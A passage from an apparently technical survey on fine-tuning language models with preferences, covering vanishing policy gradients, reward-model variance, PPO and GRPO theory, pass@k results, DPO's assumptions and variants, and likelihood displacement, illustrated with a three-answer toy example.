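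Both kinds of slowness come from the factor $\pi(y)$ in the gradient. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes one remedy, a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. With this penalty, the number of steps is polynomial in the number of actions, which is still too large to be useful when there are $10^{510}$ responses.

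Natural policy gradient removes the factor by rescaling the gradient, so that each logit moves by $\eta$ times its advantage. After $k$ steps the policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta k r(y)}$, so it equals $\pi_\beta$ with $\beta = 1/(\eta k)$. In the three-answer example with $\eta=1$, four steps give the best penalised policy for $\beta = 0.25$, and after ten steps $c$ has 83% of the probability. But for a language model, the rescaling requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the model has weights. PPO was developed from this method but does not rescale the gradient exactly.

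### Prompts with no variation in reward

Language models share their weights across all responses, so a theorem about separate logits may not describe them. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a bound for any model that chooses its tokens with a softmax. Let $\sigma_r$ be the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses to a prompt, $L$ the response length, and $G$ a bound on how strongly the logits respond to the weights. For rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient for that prompt satisfies

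$$\|\nabla J(x)\| \le 6\,L\,G\,\sigma_r^{2/3}$$

If the policy puts nearly all its probability on responses with the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if that reward is very low. Those responses have advantages near zero, and the others are too improbable to contribute much.

Suppose that only $c$ earns a reward and its probability is 0.0001. The reward's standard deviation, $\sigma_r$, is then 0.01, and the push on $c$ is 0.0001, whereas an SFT step on $c$ would push it by 0.9999. In a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues show that reinforcement learning needs time of order at least $1/\sigma_r^2$, while SFT needs at most order $\log(1/\sigma_r)$. In this example, $1/\sigma_r^2$ is 10,000 and $\log(1/\sigma_r)$ is about 5.

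They looked for such prompts in GRUE, a set of seven text-generation datasets, using PPO on GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the seven datasets had many prompts with almost no variation in reward and a low average reward. On one of these, NarrativeQA (questions about stories), the correlation between the initial variation in a prompt's reward and the later change in that reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for SFT. On IMDB film reviews it was 0.72 for both, because most prompts with little variation already had high rewards.

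When good responses are rare, the gradient is also hard to estimate from samples, which could produce the same pattern. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues trained small classifiers on tasks with so few labels that they could compute the gradient exactly. They first taught each model several labels per input, then for some inputs rewarded only a label that the model had not learned. Reinforcement learning failed to raise the reward on these inputs in a reasonable time, while SFT quickly reached the maximum.

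Adam does not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with little variation still contribute almost nothing relative to the rest. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and entropy bonuses didn't help either. On NarrativeQA, the test reward was 0.116 after reinforcement learning alone and 0.544 when SFT came first. With SFT on only 1% of the labelled inputs and for 40% of the usual steps, the combination still reached 96% of the reward it achieved with full SFT.

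The three-answer example shows the same benefit. After one SFT step on $c$, the policy gradient takes about 40 steps to raise the probability of $c$ above 50%, compared with 600 from the base model. But SFT requires someone to know the good answer, so part of the gain comes from this extra information. The experiments also used small models and no rewards learned from human feedback.

### When a more accurate reward model teaches worse

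Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy can be misleading because it ignores how far apart the rewards are. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the average variance of the reward model's scores under the starting policy. This bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one.

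The table applies one gradient step to the three-answer base model with three different rewards, all ranging from 0 to 1.

| Rewards for $a$, $b$, $c$ | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance under the base model | True score after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 (true scores) | 3 of 3 | 0.058 | 0.178 |
| 0, 0.01, 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.010 | 0.156 |
| 0, 1, 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.205 | 0.201 |

The only inaccurate reward gives the fastest start because it pushes the policy hardest from $a$ to $b$. Training on it would end with a policy that always answers $b$ and scores 0.5. Variance at the start is a poor predictor of the later stages. The second reward barely improves the score at first, but the probability of $c$ passes 50% after about 70 steps, much sooner than with the true scores, because the policy is never delayed at $b$.

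A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true score, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can take time inversely proportional to the starting probability of a good response. A third shows that which of two reward models raises the true score faster can depend on the starting policy. Both theorems assume separate logits and exact gradients. The $v^{-1/3}$ bound also assumes exact gradients but holds for general language models.

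For the main experiment, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on demonstrations and then optimised it with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each sampled response's reward with the average reward of the others. ArmoRM, a high-quality reward model, served as the true reward. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, with between 0% and 100% of the comparisons drawn from the starting policy's own responses. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, and put all the rewards on a common scale.

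The squeezed model ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. The model trained entirely on the policy's own responses ranked 66% of such pairs correctly and had a variance of 0.630. Training on the squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model beat training on ArmoRM directly, but with longer training the gains from a learned reward levelled off sooner and the true reward could fall.

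After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which was built to have low variance. Among public reward models, the best one varied across several Pythia and Llama starting policies. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not increase correspondingly.

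### What PPO and GRPO change

PPO takes several gradient steps on one batch of responses. Let $\rho$ be a response's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it, and $A$ its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big\{\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big\}$$

where the clip function limits $\rho$ to the given range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good response stops contributing to the gradient once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, so an answer that grows by this factor with each batch needs 22 batches to go from 1% to 50%. For language models, developers usually apply the limit to each token. A response of 100 tokens could then become 83 million times as likely before every token reached the limit.

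PPO's clipping does not restore a vanished gradient. At the start of each batch, $\rho = 1$ and PPO's gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient. The 2023 theorem of Razin and colleagues therefore applies to PPO, with an extra term for how far the policy has moved since the start of the batch.

Clipping makes convergence harder to prove. *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2021) explains that the set of clipped responses can keep changing during an update, and no simple formula gives the update's result. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2023) proves that a modified version of PPO-Clip converges to the best policy. With neural networks, the best of the first $T$ policies has an error of order $1/\sqrt T$, and the clipping range affects only the constant. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the standard clipped objective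 gives a squared gradient of order $1/K$ after $K$ rounds. This result is for Gaussian policies in control problems, and it assumes exact expectations and sufficiently good maximisation in every round.

GRPO does without the separate network that PPO trains to estimate advantages. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a response passes a check with probability $p$. In a very large group the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO follows

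$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big)$$

Davis and Recht (2025) show that GRPO maximises an arcsine transformation of the pass rate. This gives a prompt with a pass rate of 1% or 99% five times the weight of one with 50%.

If only $c$ passes, the division raises the push on it from 0.0099 to 0.0995 in a very large group. With eight responses, however, 92% of groups contain no $c$, and every response in them has an advantage of zero. The expected push is then 0.026, so GRPO reduces the problem of rare successes but does not remove it.

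*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the GRPO gradient as a U-statistic, an average over pairs of samples. Without the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, each pair contributes the difference between its rewards times the difference between the gradients of its log-probabilities, so a pair with equal rewards contributes nothing. The paper proves that GRPO is asymptotically as good as a policy gradient method that knows the true expected reward, and that the best group size does not depend on the length of training. The first result compares GRPO with other policy gradient methods, which also have vanishing gradients.

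Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division, is easier to analyse. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) proves that its average update points along the true gradient. The update is shorter than the gradient because the mean subtracted from each response's reward includes that reward, and in a group of eight it is 7/8 as long. If the objective is smooth and the noise has bounded variance, the average squared gradient over $T$ steps is of order $1/\sqrt T$. *Extending Group Relative Policy Optimization to Continuous Control* (2025) proves that a version for robots converges to a point where the gradient is zero, but the proof assumes that the regularisation is strong enough to prevent the policy from collapsing.

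As with LoRA, a small gradient does not guarantee a good result. At step 160 in the three-answer example, the gradient has a length of only 0.005, but the policy almost always answers $b$ and its score is half the maximum.

### New solutions or more frequent ones

If policy gradients learn so little from rare successes, reinforcement learning may mostly make existing solutions more frequent. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses passes a check. For a problem with pass rate $p$ it is

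$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems with probability 0.1, and training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0. The average pass@1 rises from 0.10 to 0.45, but the average pass@64 falls from 0.999 to 0.50.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

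Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the results. Programs had to pass unit tests, which are hard to satisfy by chance. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning on the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one correct line of reasoning on 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model on 23 of 25. Reduced randomness was only part of the reason the trained model trailed the base model, because it still trailed after Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature to match the base model's entropy.

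The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, by subtracting each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. On held-out problems of the same type as the training problems, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, even though the penalty discourages the model from moving away from the base model.

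Policy gradient theory predicts that if each problem had its own logits, small steps along the exact gradient of the pass rate would raise both the pass rate and pass@k, at every $k$, on every training problem. When training loses solvable problems, the cause must therefore lie outside that setting, such as weights shared between problems or a reward that gives partial credit. Partial credit has this effect in the three-answer example, where the chance of finding $c$ in 100 draws falls from 63% to 32% by step 160 while the expected score triples.

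Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits which problems the trained model can solve. As evidence, they show that the base model assigns high per-token probability to the trained model's responses, but they tested this on only two problems. The limit also can't be strict, because a softmax gives every response some probability, and even random tokens would include a solution given enough attempts. In practice, the limit matters if training can't raise a very low pass rate, such as one in a million, to a useful level. Training on such a problem alone would take about a million samples to find one success, consistent with the lower bound on sampling. Training on related, easier problems might raise the pass rate first, because all the problems share the same weights.

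*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims instead that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can go beyond the base model. Yue and colleagues do not rule this out. In their experiments, raising the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k, and they leave open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model. They also found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model at every $k$ they tested. Such demonstrations supply solutions that the base model would rarely or never sample, so training does not have to find them first.

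## Direct preference optimisation and its assumptions

Training on a learned reward takes two stages, and the second is often slow because it uses policy gradients. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with a single supervised loss on the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, yet it has the same optimum $\pi_\beta$ as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty under certain assumptions.

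### From reward to loss

Rearranging the formula for $\pi_\beta$ gives the reward of a response as $\beta\log(\pi_\beta/\pi_0) + \beta\log Z$. Nobody can compute $Z$ for a language model, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels $Z$. The probability that a labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$ is therefore $\sigma(m)$, with

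$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_0(y'\mid x)}$$

DPO replaces $\pi_\beta$ with the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and maximises the probability of the labellers' choices. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is now the margin between $y^+$ and $y^-$.

In the three-answer example with $\beta = 0.25$, the best policy is (0.207, 0.632, 0.161). Its values of $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ are −0.305, 0.195 and 0.695, each 0.305 below the true score. This shared offset is $\beta\log Z$, which does not affect the predicted choices.

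The gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)$$

Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks the update once the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin $m$. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

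The claim that DPO is equivalent to reward-based training rests on four premises:

- Labellers choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.
- The policy class contains $\pi_\beta$.
- The comparisons cover enough responses.
- Training minimises the loss.

### One label for each pair

Preference datasets often have only one label for each pair. Suppose a labeller compares $b$ and $c$ once and chooses $c$. The loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ keeps falling as $m$ grows, so it has no minimum, and full optimisation drives the probability of $b$ to zero for any $\beta$. A loss of 0.01 requires $m = 4.6$, which multiplies the odds of $c$ against $b$ by $e^{4.6/\beta}$. That factor is about 100 at $\beta = 1$ and $10^{20}$ at $\beta = 0.1$. The true probability of preferring $c$ is only 62%, so there is a 38% chance that the label favours $b$ and training eliminates $c$ instead.

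In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues question replacing pairwise preferences with a score for each response. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives their more general objective, which maximises the average of $\Psi(P(y\succ y'))$ minus the KL penalty, for a chosen function $\Psi$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between two scores, so choosing the log-odds as $\Psi$ gives the usual objective. If one response is preferred with probability 1, the log-odds are infinite and no finite penalty can balance them.

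Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the probability itself, which never exceeds 1. Its loss is

$$\left(m - \tfrac12\right)^2$$

With a single label for $c$ over $b$, the IPO loss is now lowest at a finite margin, $m = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.25$, this margin multiplies the odds of $c$ against $b$ by 7.4. If labellers compare the pair many times and choose $c$ with frequency $p$, the loss is lowest at $m = p - \tfrac12$. When $p$ is 62%, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.6, while DPO with unlimited labels would raise them by 7.4, the correct factor for the true scores. IPO is safer with few labels, but its optimum is no longer the policy that is best for the true scores. The survey reports that IPO avoided overfitting in a synthetic test where DPO was prone to it.

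### When the policy class is too small

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, up to a constant for each prompt, any reward function can be written as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ for some policy $\pi$. DPO therefore doesn't restrict the reward function if the model can represent any policy. A real network can represent only some policies, and therefore only some reward functions. In 2025, Gopalan and co-authors analysed DPO as a misspecified estimator, meaning one whose model class does not contain the true reward function.

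A restricted version of the three-answer example shows how much this can matter. Suppose training adjusts a single number $w$, which it adds to the logit of $b$ and subtracts from the logit of $c$. Labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and they make an unlimited number of comparisons, split equally among the three pairs. At $\beta = 0.25$ the DPO loss is lowest at $w \approx -0.96$, because two of the three kinds of comparison favour $c$. The policy becomes (0.836, 0.133, 0.031), and its expected score is 0.098, below the base model's 0.155.

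The best penalised policy in this class has $w \approx 1.97$ and an expected score of 0.37. It raises the probability of $b$, which the base model often produces, at the expense of $c$. Reinforcement learning with accurate rewards would favour this policy because its objective weights each response by how often the policy produces it, whereas DPO fits whichever comparisons the dataset contains. If the pairs come from the base model instead, 95% of them compare $a$ with $b$, and DPO reaches an expected score of 0.34.

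The result reverses if the reward model has the single adjustable number and the policy can take any form. With equally frequent pairs, reward-based training then reaches an expected score of 0.098, while DPO reaches 0.477, the true optimum for this $\beta$. Which method does better therefore depends on whether the rewards or the policy is harder to represent.

### What the comparisons must cover

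DPO can also fail when the comparisons leave out some responses. Suppose labellers again make unlimited comparisons, but only between $b$ and $c$, and each answer has its own logit. The DPO loss then fixes the odds between $b$ and $c$ but not their total probability, so the policies that minimise it have expected scores anywhere between 0 and 0.60. Gradient descent from the base model at $\beta = 0.25$ raises the logit of $c$ by 1, lowers that of $b$ by 1 and leaves that of $a$ unchanged. The wrong answer $a$ ends up with 84% of the probability, and the expected score falls to 0.097.

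Reward-based training does no better here. If a reward model has a separate score for each answer and all scores start at zero, gradient descent gives $b$ a score of −0.25 and $c$ a score of 0.25, which leads to the same policy.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that the two methods nevertheless need different kinds of coverage. They assume that the responses in the dataset come from the base model and that the learned rewards have an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on such responses. Global coverage means that no policy whatsoever can make a response more than $C$ times as likely as it is under the base model. Under this condition, the shortfall of DPO on the penalised objective is at most of order

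$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

For every response, there is a policy that always gives it, so $C$ is at least 1 divided by the smallest base probability. This bound is 100 in the three-answer example. There are more than $10^{510}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the smallest base probability is below $10^{-510}$. $C$ is then above $10^{510}$, and the guarantee has no practical value.

Their counterexample shows why DPO needs this condition. Of three possible responses, the base model produces only $y_1$ and $y_2$. Suppose DPO's implied rewards for both are too low by $\sqrt\varepsilon$, an error that the premise allows. The policy then gives each of them $e^{-\sqrt\varepsilon/\beta}$ times the probability it should, and the remaining probability goes to $y_3$. If $\sqrt\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, then $y_3$ gets 9.5%. The base model never produces $y_3$, so the KL divergence is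 infinite and the penalised objective is minus infinity.

A softmax never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the KL divergence stays finite in real models. If the base probability of $y_3$ were $10^{-20}$, the 9.5% would add about 4.2 to the KL divergence, which would lower the penalised objective by 0.42. The dataset would still almost certainly not contain $y_3$, so the DPO loss would not reflect the problem.

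Reinforcement learning samples from its own policy, so it would generate $y_3$ and apply the penalty. Song and colleagues assume that the learned reward is at most $R'$ in absolute value. The base model has a penalty of zero, so the best penalised policy's penalty can't exceed its gain in reward over the base model, which is at most $2R'$. Its KL divergence from the base model is therefore at most $2R'/\beta$. The base model needs to cover only the policies within this distance, a condition called partial coverage.

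How much this helps depends on $\beta$. If rewards span a range of 1, a response can become at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times more likely, as shown earlier. At $\beta = 0.1$ this limit is about 22,000, which is large but far below $10^{510}$. The theorem also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum. The limit on the reward is essential, because a reward model that could give $y_3$ an unlimited score would cause the same failure. In practice, developers often clip or normalise rewards.

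These results suggest adding the missing penalty to DPO. The hybrid method HyPO keeps the DPO loss on the original comparisons and adds a KL penalty computed from unlabelled responses sampled from the current policy. Song and colleagues report that, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model summarising Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49.

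### Caution about rarely seen responses

Partial coverage still requires the data to cover every policy near the base model. The pessimistic methods described earlier need the data to cover only the policy we want to match, and two variants of DPO aim for a similar guarantee.

χPO, by Huang and co-authors (2024), adds a second penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratio. In the formula for the implied reward, this replaces $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ with

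$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}$$

Making a response 50 times as likely then requires an implied reward of about $54\beta$ on this scale, compared with $3.9\beta$ under DPO. When rewards span a range of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, no response can become more than about nine times as likely, whereas the KL penalty allows a factor of 22,000. The method is therefore much less likely to promote a bad response that labellers have rarely compared with others. However, it also keeps the correct answer $c$ below 9% in the three-answer example.

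In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out that the guarantee for χPO assumes that the base model produced the responses in the dataset. Developers often violate this assumption by training on responses from other models. The paper's method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into $L$ parts and trains one DPO-style policy on each. It then gives each response the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, after adjusting for differences in scale, and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a response becomes likely only if all the policies favour it.

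For finite sets of prompts and responses, the shortfall of PEPO relative to any policy $\pi^*$ is at most of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ for $N$ comparisons, where $C^*$ averages over prompts the sum

$$\sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}$$

and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the responses. If the data comes from the toy base model, $C^*$ is 3.4 for the policy that always answers $b$ and 100 for the one that always answers $c$. The rarity of $c$ therefore does not weaken the guarantee of doing nearly as well as $b$.

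The full bound also depends on the number of possible responses, which makes it useless for real language models. The theorem's formula for $L$ gives 19 policies in the three-answer example (at 95% confidence) and about 8,200 for a single prompt with $10^{510}$ responses, but the experiments worked well with two or three.

Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from many language models. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose and then fell with more epochs, while PEPO's stabilised. With a Llama model of 8 billion weights, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons at its best epoch and χPO won 70.7% at its best. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. These experiments used a faster version of PEPO that combines the policies token by token, and the theorem does not cover this version.

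### Reaching the minimum

When each response has its own logit, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, can prove how fast gradient descent minimises the DPO loss. They measure the error as the largest gap, over all pairs, between the true difference in reward and the one that the policy implies. With exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1 and pairs drawn uniformly, the error after $T$ steps is at most

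$$0.588^{T}$$

so 27 steps bring it below one millionth. This bound does not depend on the base model's probabilities. Unlike policy gradients, which weight each answer by its current probability, DPO weights it by how often it appears in the comparisons.

Pairs with a large difference in reward contribute too little to the gradient, because the sigmoid is flat there. Shi and colleagues compensate by drawing such pairs more often, using the policy's implied rewards to find them. The error after $T$ steps is then at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$, which falls below one millionth after five steps. With noisy gradients, they prove only that a modified version reduces the error to about the size of the noise.

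Sampling uniformly from $10^{510}$ responses is infeasible, so the practical version draws pairs from the current policy and from mixtures of it with the base model. On the Safe-RLHF dataset, this method won 80.7% of comparisons with the starting model after three rounds, compared with 73.3% for ordinary DPO and 78.3% for DPO on pairs from the current policy. Sampling from the current policy thus accounts for most of the gain over ordinary DPO. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so the win rates measure how well each method optimised that reward model, not whether people would prefer the answers.

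### Comparisons from the current policy

On-policy DPO repeatedly samples pairs of responses from the current policy, obtains new labels for them and minimises the DPO loss on them. Better policies produce more informative comparisons. For example, only about six of 1,000 pairs from the toy base model contain both $b$ and $c$, compared with about 200 of 1,000 pairs from the best penalised policy at $\beta = 0.25$.

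Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that this effect can greatly reduce the number of comparisons required. They assume Bradley–Terry labels and policies that reweight the base model according to a linear score in fixed features. They also assume that the target policy belongs to this class, that its weight vector has length at most $R$, and that its features vary in every direction. A coverage coefficient $C$ measures how poorly data from a policy within distance $R$ of the target can reveal the differences that matter under the target. It can be as large as $e^{2R}$ but may be much smaller.

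In the worst case, any method that uses only comparisons from the base model needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ of them to bring the error in the weights down to $\varepsilon$. On-policy DPO needs batches of at least order $C$. With such batches, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. The total number of comparisons is of order

$$\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

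On-policy training therefore still needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons for high accuracy, but $C$ no longer multiplies that number. If we ignore constants and factors that depend on the number of features, then with $R = 5$, $C = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the offline method needs a million comparisons and on-policy DPO needs about 39,000. Both totals include an initial 10,000 comparisons that neither method can avoid.

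The penalty in each round should measure distance from the original base model. If each round penalises distance from the previous policy, the reweighting accumulates, so four rounds at $\beta = 1$ end at the best policy for $\beta = 0.25$. Kim and colleagues saw signs of this in REBEL, a related method that fits differences in reward and updates its reference each round. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 peaked at 43.8% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five.

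The table compares ordinary DPO with methods that sample from the current policy. The rows use different judges and opponents, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Experiment | Ordinary DPO | With samples from the current policy | New labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Reddit summaries, 2.8 billion weights | 44.4% | 50.5% (HyPO) | No |
| Shi and colleagues, Safe-RLHF | 73.3% | 78.3% (on-policy DPO) | Yes |
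| Shi and colleagues, Iterative-Prompt | 79.0% | 83.5% (on-policy DPO) | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 41.3% | 45.4% (on-policy DPO) | Yes |

### Where the advantage of online training comes from

In 2025, Swamy and co-authors asked why online training should help at all, since a reward model fitted to a set of comparisons cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. Sampling new responses and scoring them with that model adds no information about those preferences.

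This objection does not apply to the theorem on on-policy DPO, because each round brings new labels that follow the true preferences. The new labels may also explain part of the experimental gains. In a separate test on Reddit summaries, Kim and colleagues compared five rounds of on-policy DPO with five epochs of DPO on the first round's pairs, so the on-policy model learned from five times as many labelled pairs.

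HyPO is more informative on this question because its additional samples are unlabelled, so they add no information about preferences. They do show which responses the policy now produces, which the original dataset cannot, so training can penalise the policy for moving probability to responses outside the data. Misspecification is another possible explanation. If the true scores are simpler to represent than the best policy, a reward model can learn more than DPO from the same comparisons, as in the example with one adjustable number.

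### DPO against PPO

The original comparison between DPO and PPO favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, to summarise Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones in the dataset about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had seen in this training, the win rates against the reference summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

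In a separate experiment on film reviews, a classifier of positive sentiment defined the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO was trained on the true reward. No policy can achieve more reward than the optimal policy at the same KL divergence, so PPO must have fallen short of that optimum because of optimisation error. This shows that DPO was easier to optimise on this task, and a better-tuned PPO might have done as well.

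Later results, however, favour online methods. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tang and co-authors that repeatedly found online methods outperformed offline ones, and another by Xu and co-authors that found PPO outperformed DPO. HyPO still had a lower win rate on the summarisation task than PPO had in the 2024 paper that introduced REBEL.

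## How preference updates can lower the probability of good answers

The DPO loss depends only on how training changes the odds between the preferred and the rejected response, so the loss can fall while both responses become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

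In the three-answer example, suppose labellers prefer $b$ to $a$, and training moves $b$ from 0.29 to 0.10 and $a$ from 0.70 to 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is

$$m = 0.1\left(\log\frac{0.10}{0.29} - \log\frac{0.01}{0.70}\right) \approx 0.318$$

and the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ falls from 0.693 to 0.547. The other 0.89 of the probability goes to $c$, which appears in no comparison. With the usual true scores, the expected score rises from 0.155 to 0.94. If $c$ were a harmful answer with a score of −1, the expected score would fall from 0.135 to −0.84, and the loss would still be 0.547.

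Measuring how well the policy ranks responses does not reveal the problem either. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines preference accuracy as how often the policy has made the preferred response more likely relative to the other one, and notes that both responses may still have become less likely. In the example, this accuracy is 100%.

If each answer has its own logit, training on this one comparison cannot produce such a policy. Each step raises the logit of $b$ and lowers that of $a$, so the probability of $b$ rises relative to both other answers. With a single comparison, displacement can only come from weights that the answers share.

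### Tokens with similar vectors

The last layer of a language model gives each next token $z$ the logit $\langle W_z, h\rangle$, where $h$ is the hidden vector that represents the prompt and $W_z$ is the token's unembedding. If the preferred response $y^+$ and the dispreferred response $y^-$ are single tokens, a DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, which raises the logit of every token whose unembedding has a positive inner product with that direction.

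Suppose "No" has the unembedding $(1, 0)$, "Never" has $(1, -1)$ and "Yes" has $(-1, 1)$. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction $(0, 1)$. If the unembeddings are fixed, the logit for "No" stays the same, the logit for "Never" falls and the logit for "Yes" rises. So "No" loses probability whenever "Yes" is more likely than "Never".

The three-answer example can behave the same way. Suppose $h$ is a single number and $a$, $b$ and $c$ have fixed unembeddings 0, 1 and 3. Training the policy to prefer $b$ to $a$ then keeps increasing $h$. The probability of $b$ rises to 0.47 and then falls. Once $h$ has grown by 2.8, the policy is (0.014, 0.095, 0.89), almost the same as the displaced policy above.

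In practice training also changes the unembeddings. Razin and colleagues include this in their analysis, which treats hidden vectors as directly trainable and assumes very small steps. They prove that the log-probability of the preferred token changes more unfavourably the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle W_{y^+}, W_{y^-}\rangle + \sum_{z\ne y^+,y^-}\pi(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle$$

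The first term is large when the two tokens have similar unembeddings. The second is large when the unembeddings of other likely tokens lie in the direction of the difference between those two.

They tested this on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

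| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

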